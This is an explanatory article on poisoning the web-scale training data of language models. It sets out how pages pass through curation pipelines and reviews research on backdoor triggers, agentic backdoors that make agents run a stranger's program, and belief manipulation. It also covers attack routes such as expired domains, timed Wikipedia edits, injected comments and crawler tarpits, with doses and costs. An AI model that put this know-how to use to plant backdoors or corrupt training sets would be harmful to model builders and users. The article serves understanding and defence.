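# Data poisoning and filtering in web-scale AI training data: whether the contest settles, and what it means for consent and the data commons

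## How web pages become training data, and what counts as poisoning

Data poisoning means planting material in a machine-learning model's training data so that the model turns out worse than its builders intended, or different from it. Early research dealt with small datasets that people had checked by hand. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from trillions of words, most of them from web pages that nobody has checked. Corpus builders are the companies and projects that collect, filter and assemble these training sets. Because anyone can publish a web page, they take in text from strangers, some of whom want the model to fail.

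### From web page to training set

Suppose someone posts a guide to repairing an old bicycle hub on a personal website. Its route into a language model usually begins with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of the pages it finds. Large AI companies run their own crawlers, and many also use Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. It releases a new crawl about once a month, and the November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages. The guide doesn't have to be popular to be included, but Common Crawl gives priority to addresses close to the well-connected core of the web. Its crawler also skips pages that carry the right machine-readable opt-out signal.

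A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of this archive. Common Crawl is also a source for the newer frontier model Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). The summary lists it alongside pages from the company's own crawler and puts the text corpus at more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

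Few companies publish what happens to a page after that. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did so in *Olmo 3*, releasing the data, code and document counts behind a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, running to the end of 2024.

Text extraction software first strips away the page's code and tries to keep only the meaningful text. A series of simple rules then removes spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English. The bicycle guide passes these rules, which cut the collection by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents.

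Most of the remaining documents were copies. Removing exact duplicates left 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-duplicates left 9.8 billion. Where the crawls held several almost identical versions of a page, the builders kept the most recent one. Finally, they cut long passages that recurred across the collection, such as standard headers and footers, which left 9.7 billion documents.

A small classifier then gave every page a quality score. Ettinger and colleagues had trained it to tell ordinary web text from a set of good examples, including chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The score measures how closely a page resembles those examples, so a clear, helpful-sounding guide scores well even if its advice is wrong. The builders dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times.

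The final mix contained 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one for every eighty at the start. This ratio doesn't give the odds that any particular page was kept, because the starting count includes repeat visits to the same addresses, pages in other languages and a great deal of spam. Web pages supplied about 76% of the tokens, and the rest came from academic papers, computer code, mathematics and encyclopedias.

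This sequence of steps is a curation pipeline, and most corpus builders use something like it. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing web data, describes Common Crawl pipelines as having largely the same core design. The pipeline for *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a model with 20.7 trillion tokens of training data, also extracted text, blocked known malicious sites, filtered by language, merged duplicates and applied learned quality filters. It kept Chinese as well as English and added a classifier for sensitive content. This similarity between pipelines probably helps poisoners, because a page that gets through one has a fair chance of getting through another.

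None of these steps checks specifically for poison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that the usual filters target low-quality text and judge whole documents. They may therefore miss a paragraph planted in an otherwise decent page.

### What later training adds

Training on the finished mix is called pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next token and adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to reduce its errors. It learns grammar, facts and styles this way, along with falsehoods that occur often enough. For Olmo 3, base-model training took more than 90% of the computing power.

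The next stage, called midtraining, was shorter and used 100 billion tokens, with a heavier share of mathematics, code and question-answering. More than a fifth of those tokens came from high-quality Common Crawl pages, so the model could train again on a page that had scored well. Much of the rest was synthetic text, written by other models, sometimes by rewriting material from the web. Ettinger and colleagues had a model turn Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions. A claim from the web can therefore reappear in the training data in different words, with no trace of the page it came from.

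Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then on tasks with rewards for success. Much of the post-training data comes from other models or from paid workers, and Anthropic also uses chats from users who allow it. Someone who can only publish web pages therefore influences pretraining more than post-training. Post-training can weaken the effects of poisoning, but the corpus builder cannot count on it to remove them all. Retraining without the poisoned pages is the sure remedy, but it is very expensive.

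### What counts as poisoning

Models cope fairly well with ordinary mistakes on the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this tolerance for random noise with the effect of deliberately chosen noise, a minuscule amount of which can produce specific errors. A poisoner is anyone who places material on the web intending that a model trained on it will behave worse or differently, whatever the motive. Someone who publishes the wrong bolt size to spoil a model's repair advice is therefore a poisoner, while a blogger who gets the size wrong by accident is not. The two pages may be identical, so a corpus builder, who sees only the page, can't always tell which is which.

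Poisoners have three broad aims. One is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A backdoored model might answer normally until a prompt includes a particular odd phrase, and then produce gibberish. Testing is unlikely to find this because ordinary test questions do not contain the phrase. Souly and colleagues showed in 2025 that as few as 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

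Belief manipulation needs no trigger, because the poisoner wants the model to favour a claim, a brand or a political narrative whenever the subject comes up. Graf and colleagues tested this by training models on short texts asserting, for example, that Citroën makes better cars than Renault for rough roads. They measured whether the models favoured Citroën in new comparisons.

Quality degradation is poisoning meant to make a model worse in general. A website's owner might serve crawlers many pages of code with small bugs, hoping that future models will write buggier code.

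These aims can overlap. Graf and colleagues classify making a model answer certain phrases with nonsense as degrading its quality, because the purpose is to deny users a useful answer, but the mechanism is a backdoor. The mechanism is the better guide to how hard an attack is, because little other training text contains a rare trigger phrase, whereas an attack meant to make a model worse at everything has to outweigh a vast amount of ordinary text.

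### Training data and live search

The best-known recent example of "poisoning" is probably not poisoning in this sense. In early 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for a personal website about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. The article ranked Germain first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries at the top of Google Search were repeating the story, though Claude did not. Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, presented the episode as proof that poisoning training data requires only a website.

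The timing rules that out as an explanation, because a page can't go from a personal website into a model's weights overnight. A Common Crawl release takes weeks to collect; the July 2026 crawl ran from July 7 to July 25. Filtering and training then take more time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, gives June as the end of the model's knowledge, and the newest web pages in Olmo 3's pretraining mix were most of a year old when the model came out.

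The chatbots found the article by searching the web. Many chatbots look up live pages when a question calls for it, give the text to the model and compose an answer from it. This is called retrieval, and it doesn't change the model's weights. When Germain edited the article to insist that it was not satire, the chatbots seemed for a while to give the claim more credence, which could not have happened if the belief had been fixed during training. A Business Insider reporter then published a rival claim to the title, but the chatbots kept naming Germain. In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain told Pierre-Louis that other pages, including the BBC's own article about the hoax, had given the original more weight in search.

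The two problems call for different defences. A misleading page that works through search takes effect at once, but loses its effect when it disappears or the search engine ranks it lower. Poison in training data may take months to show any effect, and its author cannot know whether the page will end up in a finished training set (the chance of this is called its inclusion probability). Deleting the page from the web does not change models that have already learned from it.

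The same page can still be used in both ways. Crawlers could find the hot-dog article on the open web, and some future model may well train on it, along with the news coverage explaining that it was a joke.

### Who the poisoners are

Hostile attackers want to damage a model or harm the people who use it. Carlini and colleagues assumed that even an attacker with little skill or money could tamper with a few web pages. Protesters object to the AI industry itself. The Poison Fountain campaign, for example, asks website owners to feed corrupted material to AI crawlers. Rights holders, such as artists and programmers, want to stop models from learning from their work, or to make the attempt costly. Propagandists want chatbots to repeat their narratives to the public. Graf and colleagues model them on the operators of social-media bot networks, where one person posts comments through many automated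 accounts. Marketers want the model to recommend their product.

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. Writing pages to influence models may spread most easily in marketing, where the incentive is plain and the work looks respectable. Germain told Pierre-Louis of a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "what is the best" questions cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. That effect also comes from search rather than training, but the same companies have reason to want their pages in the training data, and Common Crawl published a post in 2025 urging businesses to get their content into its dataset. Taken literally, the definition of a poisoner includes someone who writes an honest product page to sway a future model. That is awkward, but a corpus builder who wants impartial recommendations has some reason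 to worry about large amounts of honest self-promotion as well as fake reviews.

### What "stable" could mean

Whether this contest settles depends on what would count as settling. There are four possible outcomes.

Poisoning could die out if filters or training methods became good enough that planting material was no longer worth the trouble. Failed attacks alone would not show that it had died out, since a poisoner may keep failing for years if each attempt takes little effort.

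Poisoning could persist at a steady level, as email spam has. Poisoners would keep publishing, a small share of their pages would get through, and corpus builders would put up with it because stricter filters would throw away too much good text.

The contest could also cycle. Builders block one form of poison, and poisoners move to another. Because filters cost money and discard useful pages, builders eventually relax the old filter, and the old poison comes back. Averaged over several years, this might look like a steady level of poisoning, but a filter's success this year would be a poor guide to its value two years later.

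Alternatively, the open web could close. Website owners would put their pages behind logins and crawler blocks, and corpus builders would turn to sources they can vouch for. Anthropic already reports using licensed datasets, other private data, synthetic text and physical texts alongside what it crawls. Poisoning would decline in this case too, so we could not distinguish it from the first outcome by counting attacks. The closure would hurt everyone else who relies on the data commons, the stock of openly accessible web data that many parties use and none fully controls.

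Whether the contest settles may depend on what the poisoner is trying to do. Backdoors that take a few hundred documents to plant could remain a threat long after attempts to degrade models in general stop being worth the effort.

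## How much poison it takes to change a model

A thousand poisoned documents may change a model a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how the number an attack needs grows as builders add clean text. If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, a larger training set offers no protection, and it may help the poisoner by taking in more of the web. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, the poisoner must plant more documents as the training set grows, which fewer people can do. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that simple backdoors need a roughly fixed number of documents, while damage to a model's general quality depends on the poisoned share. Belief manipulation seems to fall somewhere in between.

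### Backdoors

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2024) assumed a poisoner who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data, which is 260 million tokens in a training set of 260 billion. On this view, large models were fairly safe simply because they trained on so much text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, or weights. The researchers trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. They scattered 100, 250 or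 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination of model size, data amount and poison count three times.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to do the same. To find out whether it had learned this, the researchers measured perplexity, a standard score for how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the successive tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

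perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n ).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Gibberish has a much higher perplexity than sensible prose. Souly and colleagues counted a backdoor as successful if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. At Zhang and colleagues' rate of 0.1%, the 13-billion-parameter model would have received about 600 times as much poison. The backdoor also tended to appear at the same point in training, after the models had processed a similar number of poisoned documents.

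Larger models learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues suggest that this may offset the extra clean text these models are trained on, which rarely contains the trigger anyway.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open research models, and continued its training with a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. Although they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success still followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. It also made little difference whether they introduced the poison a quarter of the way through training, halfway or near the end.

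Poisoning was less efficient when the poisoned examples were bunched together. Models train on batches of examples and adjust their weights after each batch, and the researchers suspect that a model needs several adjustments to learn the backdoor. This probably wouldn't hinder a real attacker, whose pages would be scattered through the data anyway.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the German backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The researchers fitted a curve to these results in which the required number barely grows, rising with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. They warn that other formulas would fit almost as well.

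### How far the 250-document result extends

The 13-billion-parameter model still appears to be the largest in any published test of this kind. Frontier models are much larger and train on far more text. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly through 10 trillion tokens, there would be one every 40 billion tokens, compared with one every billion for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained.

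The wider gaps could matter because backdoors fade. When the researchers trained poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, or roughly 3.6 billion tokens, the German backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they did too few runs to show a clear pattern. In a related test, phrases that merely resembled the trigger also set off the backdoor at first, but clean training soon corrected this. The remaining backdoor was therefore weaker but harder to discover by accident. Nobody has tested whether the effect of one poisoned document would wear off before the next appeared 40 billion tokens later.

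The planted behaviour was also very simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a frontier model.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more dangerous attack, a backdoor meant to make an AI agent download and run a stranger's program. They trained models of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer.

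At a poison rate of 0.1%, the attack worked well when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. The largest model issued the malicious command in about half of all attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The 32-attempt figure was 51.9% for the mid-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest, so larger models were more vulnerable. A rare string of symbols was a much weaker trigger, with a success rate of 10.5% in the largest model.

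Hu and colleagues then cut the dose for the rare-string version. The success rate fell from 20% with about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of the data) to 1.4% in a matching run with 2,500 (0.0005%). These were single runs, and an intermediate dose did slightly worse than the smallest one, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed produced only a weak backdoor. Complicated behaviour may therefore need a much larger dose, although Hu and colleagues did not try the small doses with the more effective file-path trigger. They also trained every model on the same amount of text, so their experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters for this kind of backdoor.

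It does show that a backdoor can survive ordinary post-training. In most runs with the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded much more often after the first stage of post-training, probably because that stage taught the model the format in which agents receive requests. Souly and colleagues had seen the opposite in a smaller test, where 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English almost eliminated the German backdoor from Pythia. But those examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose corrective examples so well.

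### Belief manipulation

A poisoner who wants a model to prefer Citroën to Renault has more existing text to compete with, because the web already contains plenty about both. The experiment by Graf and colleagues gives some idea of how much poison this takes. They tested Citroën against Renault, Boeing against Airbus, and Pfizer against Moderna, using models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and poison that made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

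For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring one side. They used 40 as poison, repeating them as often as the dose required, and kept 20 for testing. In the test, they compared two versions of the same answer with the names swapped and recorded which one the model assigned a higher probability. A model with no preference would assign the higher probability to the version favouring the poisoner's side about half the time.

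These are the results for the largest model, averaged over the three pairs:

| Poison rate | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The smallest dose produced more than half of the full effect, and raising the dose from 0.01% to 0.1% added almost nothing, so repeating the same claims beyond a certain point seems to have little further effect.

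Most of the effect then disappeared during instruction tuning, the post-training stage in which the model learns from examples of good answers. At the 0.1% dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. At the lower doses, the largest model kept more, about 18% and 21%, but these percentages describe shifts of only two or three points. With 20 test questions per pair, much of that could be noise.

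Hu and colleagues found the reverse, with backdoors surviving better in larger models. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why, but the variety of the poison may be one reason. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts, whereas Hu and colleagues generated documents on thousands of technical topics in dozens of styles, which may have taught the models something more general. The form of the text mattered in both studies, but the results differed. Hu and colleagues found that plain statements of the trigger rule worked better than imitation chat transcripts. In Graf and colleagues' study, poison without question-and-answer labels worked well in pretraining but left no trace in the largest model after instruction tuning.

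Graf and colleagues set their doses as shares of the training text, but their results suggest that the absolute amount of poison may matter too. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a 0.01% dose for the smallest model and a 0.001% dose for the 709-million-parameter model were both between 260,000 and 285,000 tokens. The shifts after pretraining were similar, at 9.5 and 11.1 points, even though the shares differed by a factor of ten. But the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16 points with about 600,000 tokens of poison, while the largest model shifted by only 11.2 with 520,000, so dilution probably matters to some extent.

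The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a belief in a model presumably depends on how much other text covers the same subject, rather than on the size of the whole training set. If so, planting a claim about an obscure product or a little-known person should take far fewer documents than changing a model's view of Boeing.

### Quality degradation

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how a model's overall quality falls as the dose of poison grows. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing poisoned chat transcripts, in which the assistant replied with gibberish or suddenly switched to French. They compared each model with an unpoisoned one that had the same design, amount of training and schedule. They used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do because they wanted to measure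 general damage.

Their measure of damage, Δ, is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. If the clean twin has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned model has 21, Δ is 0.05, or 5%. The results roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, C sets the scale of the damage, and the exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison becomes scarcer. Both C and a changed during training, and both were higher in larger models when Halder and colleagues compared them at the end of a standard training budget.

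The simplest theory predicts an exponent of exactly 2. Training moves a model's weights towards the point where its loss, a measure of its prediction errors, is lowest. Near that point the loss curves like the bottom of a bowl, rising with the square of the distance from the lowest point. A small share of poison shifts the weights by a distance proportional to ε. With a single weight, a shift of kε raises the clean loss by ½G(kε)², where G is the curvature of the bowl. Halder and colleagues proved that the same holds for any number of weights, provided that the loss is smooth and the clean model has reached the bottom.

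Their measured exponents weren't whole numbers, so real training must break one of these conditions. The explanation they propose involves heavy-tailed data, in which extreme cases are rare but together carry a good deal of the useful information. Suppose a learning method limits the influence of extreme examples by cutting them off at some threshold τ. A higher threshold preserves more of the clean information, so the error from cutting it off shrinks as τ^(−β). But it also gives the poison more influence, which grows as ετ^γ. (The exponents β and γ depend on the data and the poison.) The two errors balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and both are then proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)). Since the loss grows with the square of the error,

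a = 2β / (β + γ),

which can be a fraction. If extreme cases become less important, β grows and the exponent approaches 2 again.

Language models have no explicit threshold of this kind. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training has a similar effect, because a model learns some features quickly and others so slowly that it hasn't finished learning them when training stops. They found signs of the necessary heavy tail in a 168-million-parameter model. Putting their measurement into their formula, with the neutral values they suggest for the other quantities, gives an exponent of about 1.14. This is a theoretical estimate rather than a fit to the damage they observed, and they present the extension of their solvable model to real language models as a hypothesis.

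The exponent matters a great deal to someone with little poison. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a 1% dose raises a model's perplexity by 5%. The damage at lower doses would then be:

| Exponent | 1% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.01% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1.14 | 5% | 0.36% | 0.026% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.05% | 0.0005% |

Exponents below 1 are also possible, and they favour the poisoner. In one version of the solvable model, the exponent is 1 when there is plenty of clean data for every feature. When clean data is scarce, a single bad example can do lasting harm because there are few good ones to outweigh it, and the same model gives an exponent of 0.5. A hundredfold cut in poison then reduces the damage only tenfold.

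A careful poisoner may be able to do more damage than these experiments suggest. The gibberish and the French always followed a distinctive string of symbols, so a model could learn to produce the bad behaviour only after that string. Believable mistakes in ordinary text would be harder to separate from the rest. Perplexity is also a poor test for such mistakes, because a model can predict clean text well and still write code with subtle bugs.

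### What one person can afford

If the result of Souly and colleagues holds for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a simple backdoor would still take only about 420,000 tokens of poison, roughly the length of three or four novels. One person could produce that in a day with a language model. The poisoner would have to publish more than the 250 documents needed, since some might not be included in the corpus, but one person with some automation could publish even a hundred times as many. The strongest attack by Hu and colleagues used half a million varied documents, which would take a well-organised effort.

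The effort needed to manipulate a model's beliefs depends heavily on whether the absolute amount of poison matters or its share of the training data. The smallest dose that clearly shifted Graf and colleagues' largest model was about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments of the length they used. If the absolute amount matters, one person with automated accounts could supply that many. If the share matters, the same 0.001% of 10 trillion tokens would take about two million comments, which would require a marketing agency or a government. Either attack might achieve little if instruction tuning erases most of the effect in large models.

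No individual could degrade a model's general performance. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data would take 10 billion tokens, or about six million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. A program could easily generate that much text, but getting it into the training set would take roughly 6,000 websites, each with 1,000 pages that survive filtering. A single protester with 1,000 such pages would supply less than 0.00002% of the data. In the illustration above, with an exponent of 1, that would raise the model's perplexity by less than 0.0001%.

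A protester is more likely to succeed with a narrower target. A thousand pages of bad code in a rarely used programming language might be a substantial share of the model's training data on that language.

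## How poisoned pages get through crawling and filtering

The doses in the previous section count the poisoned documents that a model trains on. The number of pages a poisoner must publish to reach a given dose depends on the inclusion probability, the chance that a published page ends up in the training data. Researchers rarely measured this probability before 2026. Instead, they looked for places where a poisoner could be almost certain that their content would be included.

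### Expired domains and timed edits

Carlini and colleagues found two such places in 2023, one of them in image datasets. LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, is a list of web addresses and captions without the pictures themselves, because storing and redistributing them would be expensive and would raise copyright and privacy problems. Users download the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years after LAION compiled the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and a poisoner can buy one and serve a different picture from the same address. The caption stays the same, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled as an apple.

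At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, cost no more than $60 a year. To find out whether people still downloaded the images in such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset they studied and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then swapped images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. Swapping 1,000 images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model misidentify the chosen picture in 60% of cases. In a second test, the same number of swapped images made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe in 90% of cases.

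Wikipedia was the other weak point. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but model builders train on periodic snapshots of the site. The snapshot software copied English Wikipedia twice a month, working through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so a poisoner could predict when it would reach a particular article, usually to within half an hour. A false edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer soon removed it from the live page.

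Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit records that a poisoner could get false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, partly because software copies smaller editions faster and on a more predictable schedule. They made no edits themselves and acknowledge that editing limits and bans would probably keep a poisoner below these figures.

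They also looked for evidence that someone had already used the expired-domain method. The only match was a domain reseller whose site returned an advertisement for every image request.

### What dataset makers did about it

Cryptographic hashes would protect the image datasets. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. If a dataset's maker publishes a hash for every image, the download software can discard any image that no longer matches its hash. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download tool.

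Checking images against their original hashes excludes a lot of data. One of the six datasets, Conceptual Captions, listed 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had presumably resized or re-saved most of the others innocently. Requiring matching hashes would therefore exclude more than 60% of the images that were still available. Hashes were optional in LAION-400M because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

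The problem has persisted. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis on the reliability of machine learning, still described targeted attacks on LAION as fairly easy because so many of its links had gone dead. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids the risk by hosting its own copies of the images, which its makers can do because they believe all the images are in the public domain. But *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding part of another image dataset, Incidents1M, from a list of URLs. The download software checked that each file had arrived complete, a check that wouldn't reveal whether someone had replaced the picture.

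For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying corrections from trusted editors before release. They estimated that editors undo 50% of vandalism within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

These measures would do little for ordinary web pages, because Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors to correct it. Ordinary pages also matter far more to a text model than Wikipedia does. Graf and colleagues found that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training corpus for Olmo 3.

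### Comments on other people's websites

Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability for poison that someone posts in the comments under articles and blog posts. Comments let a poisoner reach thousands of established websites without owning any of them. The researchers' method, called HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

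The second and third probabilities apply only to pages that got through the stage before. The filtering stage has three steps, so the full calculation looks like this:

| Step | Share that gets through | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language checks | 40.4% | 0.28% |
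| The page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The first figure comes from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl's December 2025 release. To get the other figures, Graf and colleagues replaced the comments on saved copies of pages with poison averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the extraction software and filters used for Olmo 3. Removing duplicates did not change the result.

A poisoner would therefore have to try about 192,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to get 250 documents into a training set, which can be enough to plant a simple backdoor. Doing this by hand would be impractical, but Graf and colleagues consider it feasible with automated accounts.

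However, this calculation assumes that the poisoner picks pages at random, and nearly 97% of pages have no comments. On pages with comments, the chance of inclusion is about 4% (71.9% × 5.5%), so about 6,300 comments would be enough. On the more favourable assumption in the previous section, 10,000 comments might shift a large model's view of a brand, and getting that many included would take about 250,000 attempts. Many comment sections also require an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or 23%, let visitors post without one.

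The wording of a comment seems to matter less than the page it appears on. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for poisoned pages, a difference the researchers didn't consider significant. They also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve survival. A comment of about 40 words probably has little effect on filters that judge the whole page. A poisoner therefore can't do much to improve the odds, but the claims in a comment also have almost no effect on whether the page passes, and one comment that got through said that gravity does not exist in Australia.

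The researchers simulated all of these injections, because posting poison on real websites might have harmed their owners and readers, and posted real comments only on test sites running on their own machines. Their estimate therefore leaves out spam filters, moderators and limits on automated posting. It also starts with pages that Common Crawl had already saved, so it doesn't account for whether the crawler would return before a moderator deletes the comment. The true figure is probably lower, perhaps much lower on well-run sites, though abandoned blogs may have no one to delete comments. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments, so stricter default settings there would close many comment sections to automated posting and could lower the figure further.

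### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues found that text from online advertisements doesn't reach the training data, although advertising looks like an even easier route because an advertiser can appear on thousands of websites without each owner approving the advertisement. Common Crawl saves a page's code as the server sends it, without running the scripts a browser would run. Most advertisements arrive only when a script requests them from an advertising network to fill an empty space. Of the more than a million advertising spaces the researchers examined on saved pages, 93% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

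Some other crawlers run scripts, so Graf and colleagues also loaded 10,000 pages with scripts running. Most of the advertisements then appeared, but three-quarters of the ad spaces were frames whose contents browsers keep separate from the rest of the page for security. About 6% of the spaces put text into the page itself, but advertisers had written none of it. The text consisted of Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code.

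This protection is a side effect of how advertising networks operate. It doesn't extend to sponsored articles, which Graf and colleagues left out because website owners approve them individually. A sponsored article is part of the page's own text, so a crawler would presumably save it like any other article.

### What machine rewriting removes

Graf and colleagues tested what happens to poison when corpus builders have a language model rewrite web pages. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages that had passed the filters, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia.

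| Type of poison | What had to survive | How often it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the prompt after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claims favouring a brand | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting documents almost eliminates backdoors that depend on exact strings, because a good paraphrase drops whatever looks like noise. The harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, but usually without the trigger that would have kept the behaviour hidden. Claims about brands mostly survived, because a paraphrase is meant to preserve meaning.

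Of 250 gibberish documents, only about three would still work after rewriting. That would protect a builder who trained only on rewritten text, but most of Olmo 3's pretraining data, for example, was original web pages. Less conspicuous triggers may also survive rewriting more often. Hu and colleagues found that a file path containing a company's name worked very well as a trigger. A paraphrase might keep the path because it looks like an important detail, but nobody seems to have tested this.

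### Tarpits

Some website owners use tarpits, which lead crawlers into an endless maze of generated pages. These owners care more about keeping a crawler busy than about getting anything past a filter. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* introduced many people to Nepenthes, a tarpit that a pseudonymous programmer, Aaron B, released in January 2025.

A website owner who uses Nepenthes adds a link to the maze on the site. Each page in the maze contains dozens of links to other generated pages, so a crawler that follows every link never reaches the end. According to the project description quoted by OSnews, a given address always returns the same page, which makes the maze look like a collection of ordinary files. Nepenthes serves the pages slowly to waste the crawler's time and limit the load on the owner's server.

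The owner can also fill the pages with text from a Markov generator, which chooses each word based on what tends to follow the previous words in a sample text. The result resembles English for a few words at a time but makes no sense as a whole. According to the project description, the text is intended to damage AI models trained on it.

Iocaine, a similar tool, sits in front of a website and sends generated garbage to suspected AI crawlers and the real pages to everyone else. It doesn't try to slow the crawlers down. In an interview with Open Source Security (2026), its developer explained that every link in the maze of generated pages contains a marker that appears nowhere else on the site. If the same crawler or a different one later requests that address, the software recognises the marker and sends the crawler back into the maze. The project still advertises itself as "the deadliest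 poison known to AI", but its 2026 description emphasises reducing the load that crawlers place on websites more than poisoning.

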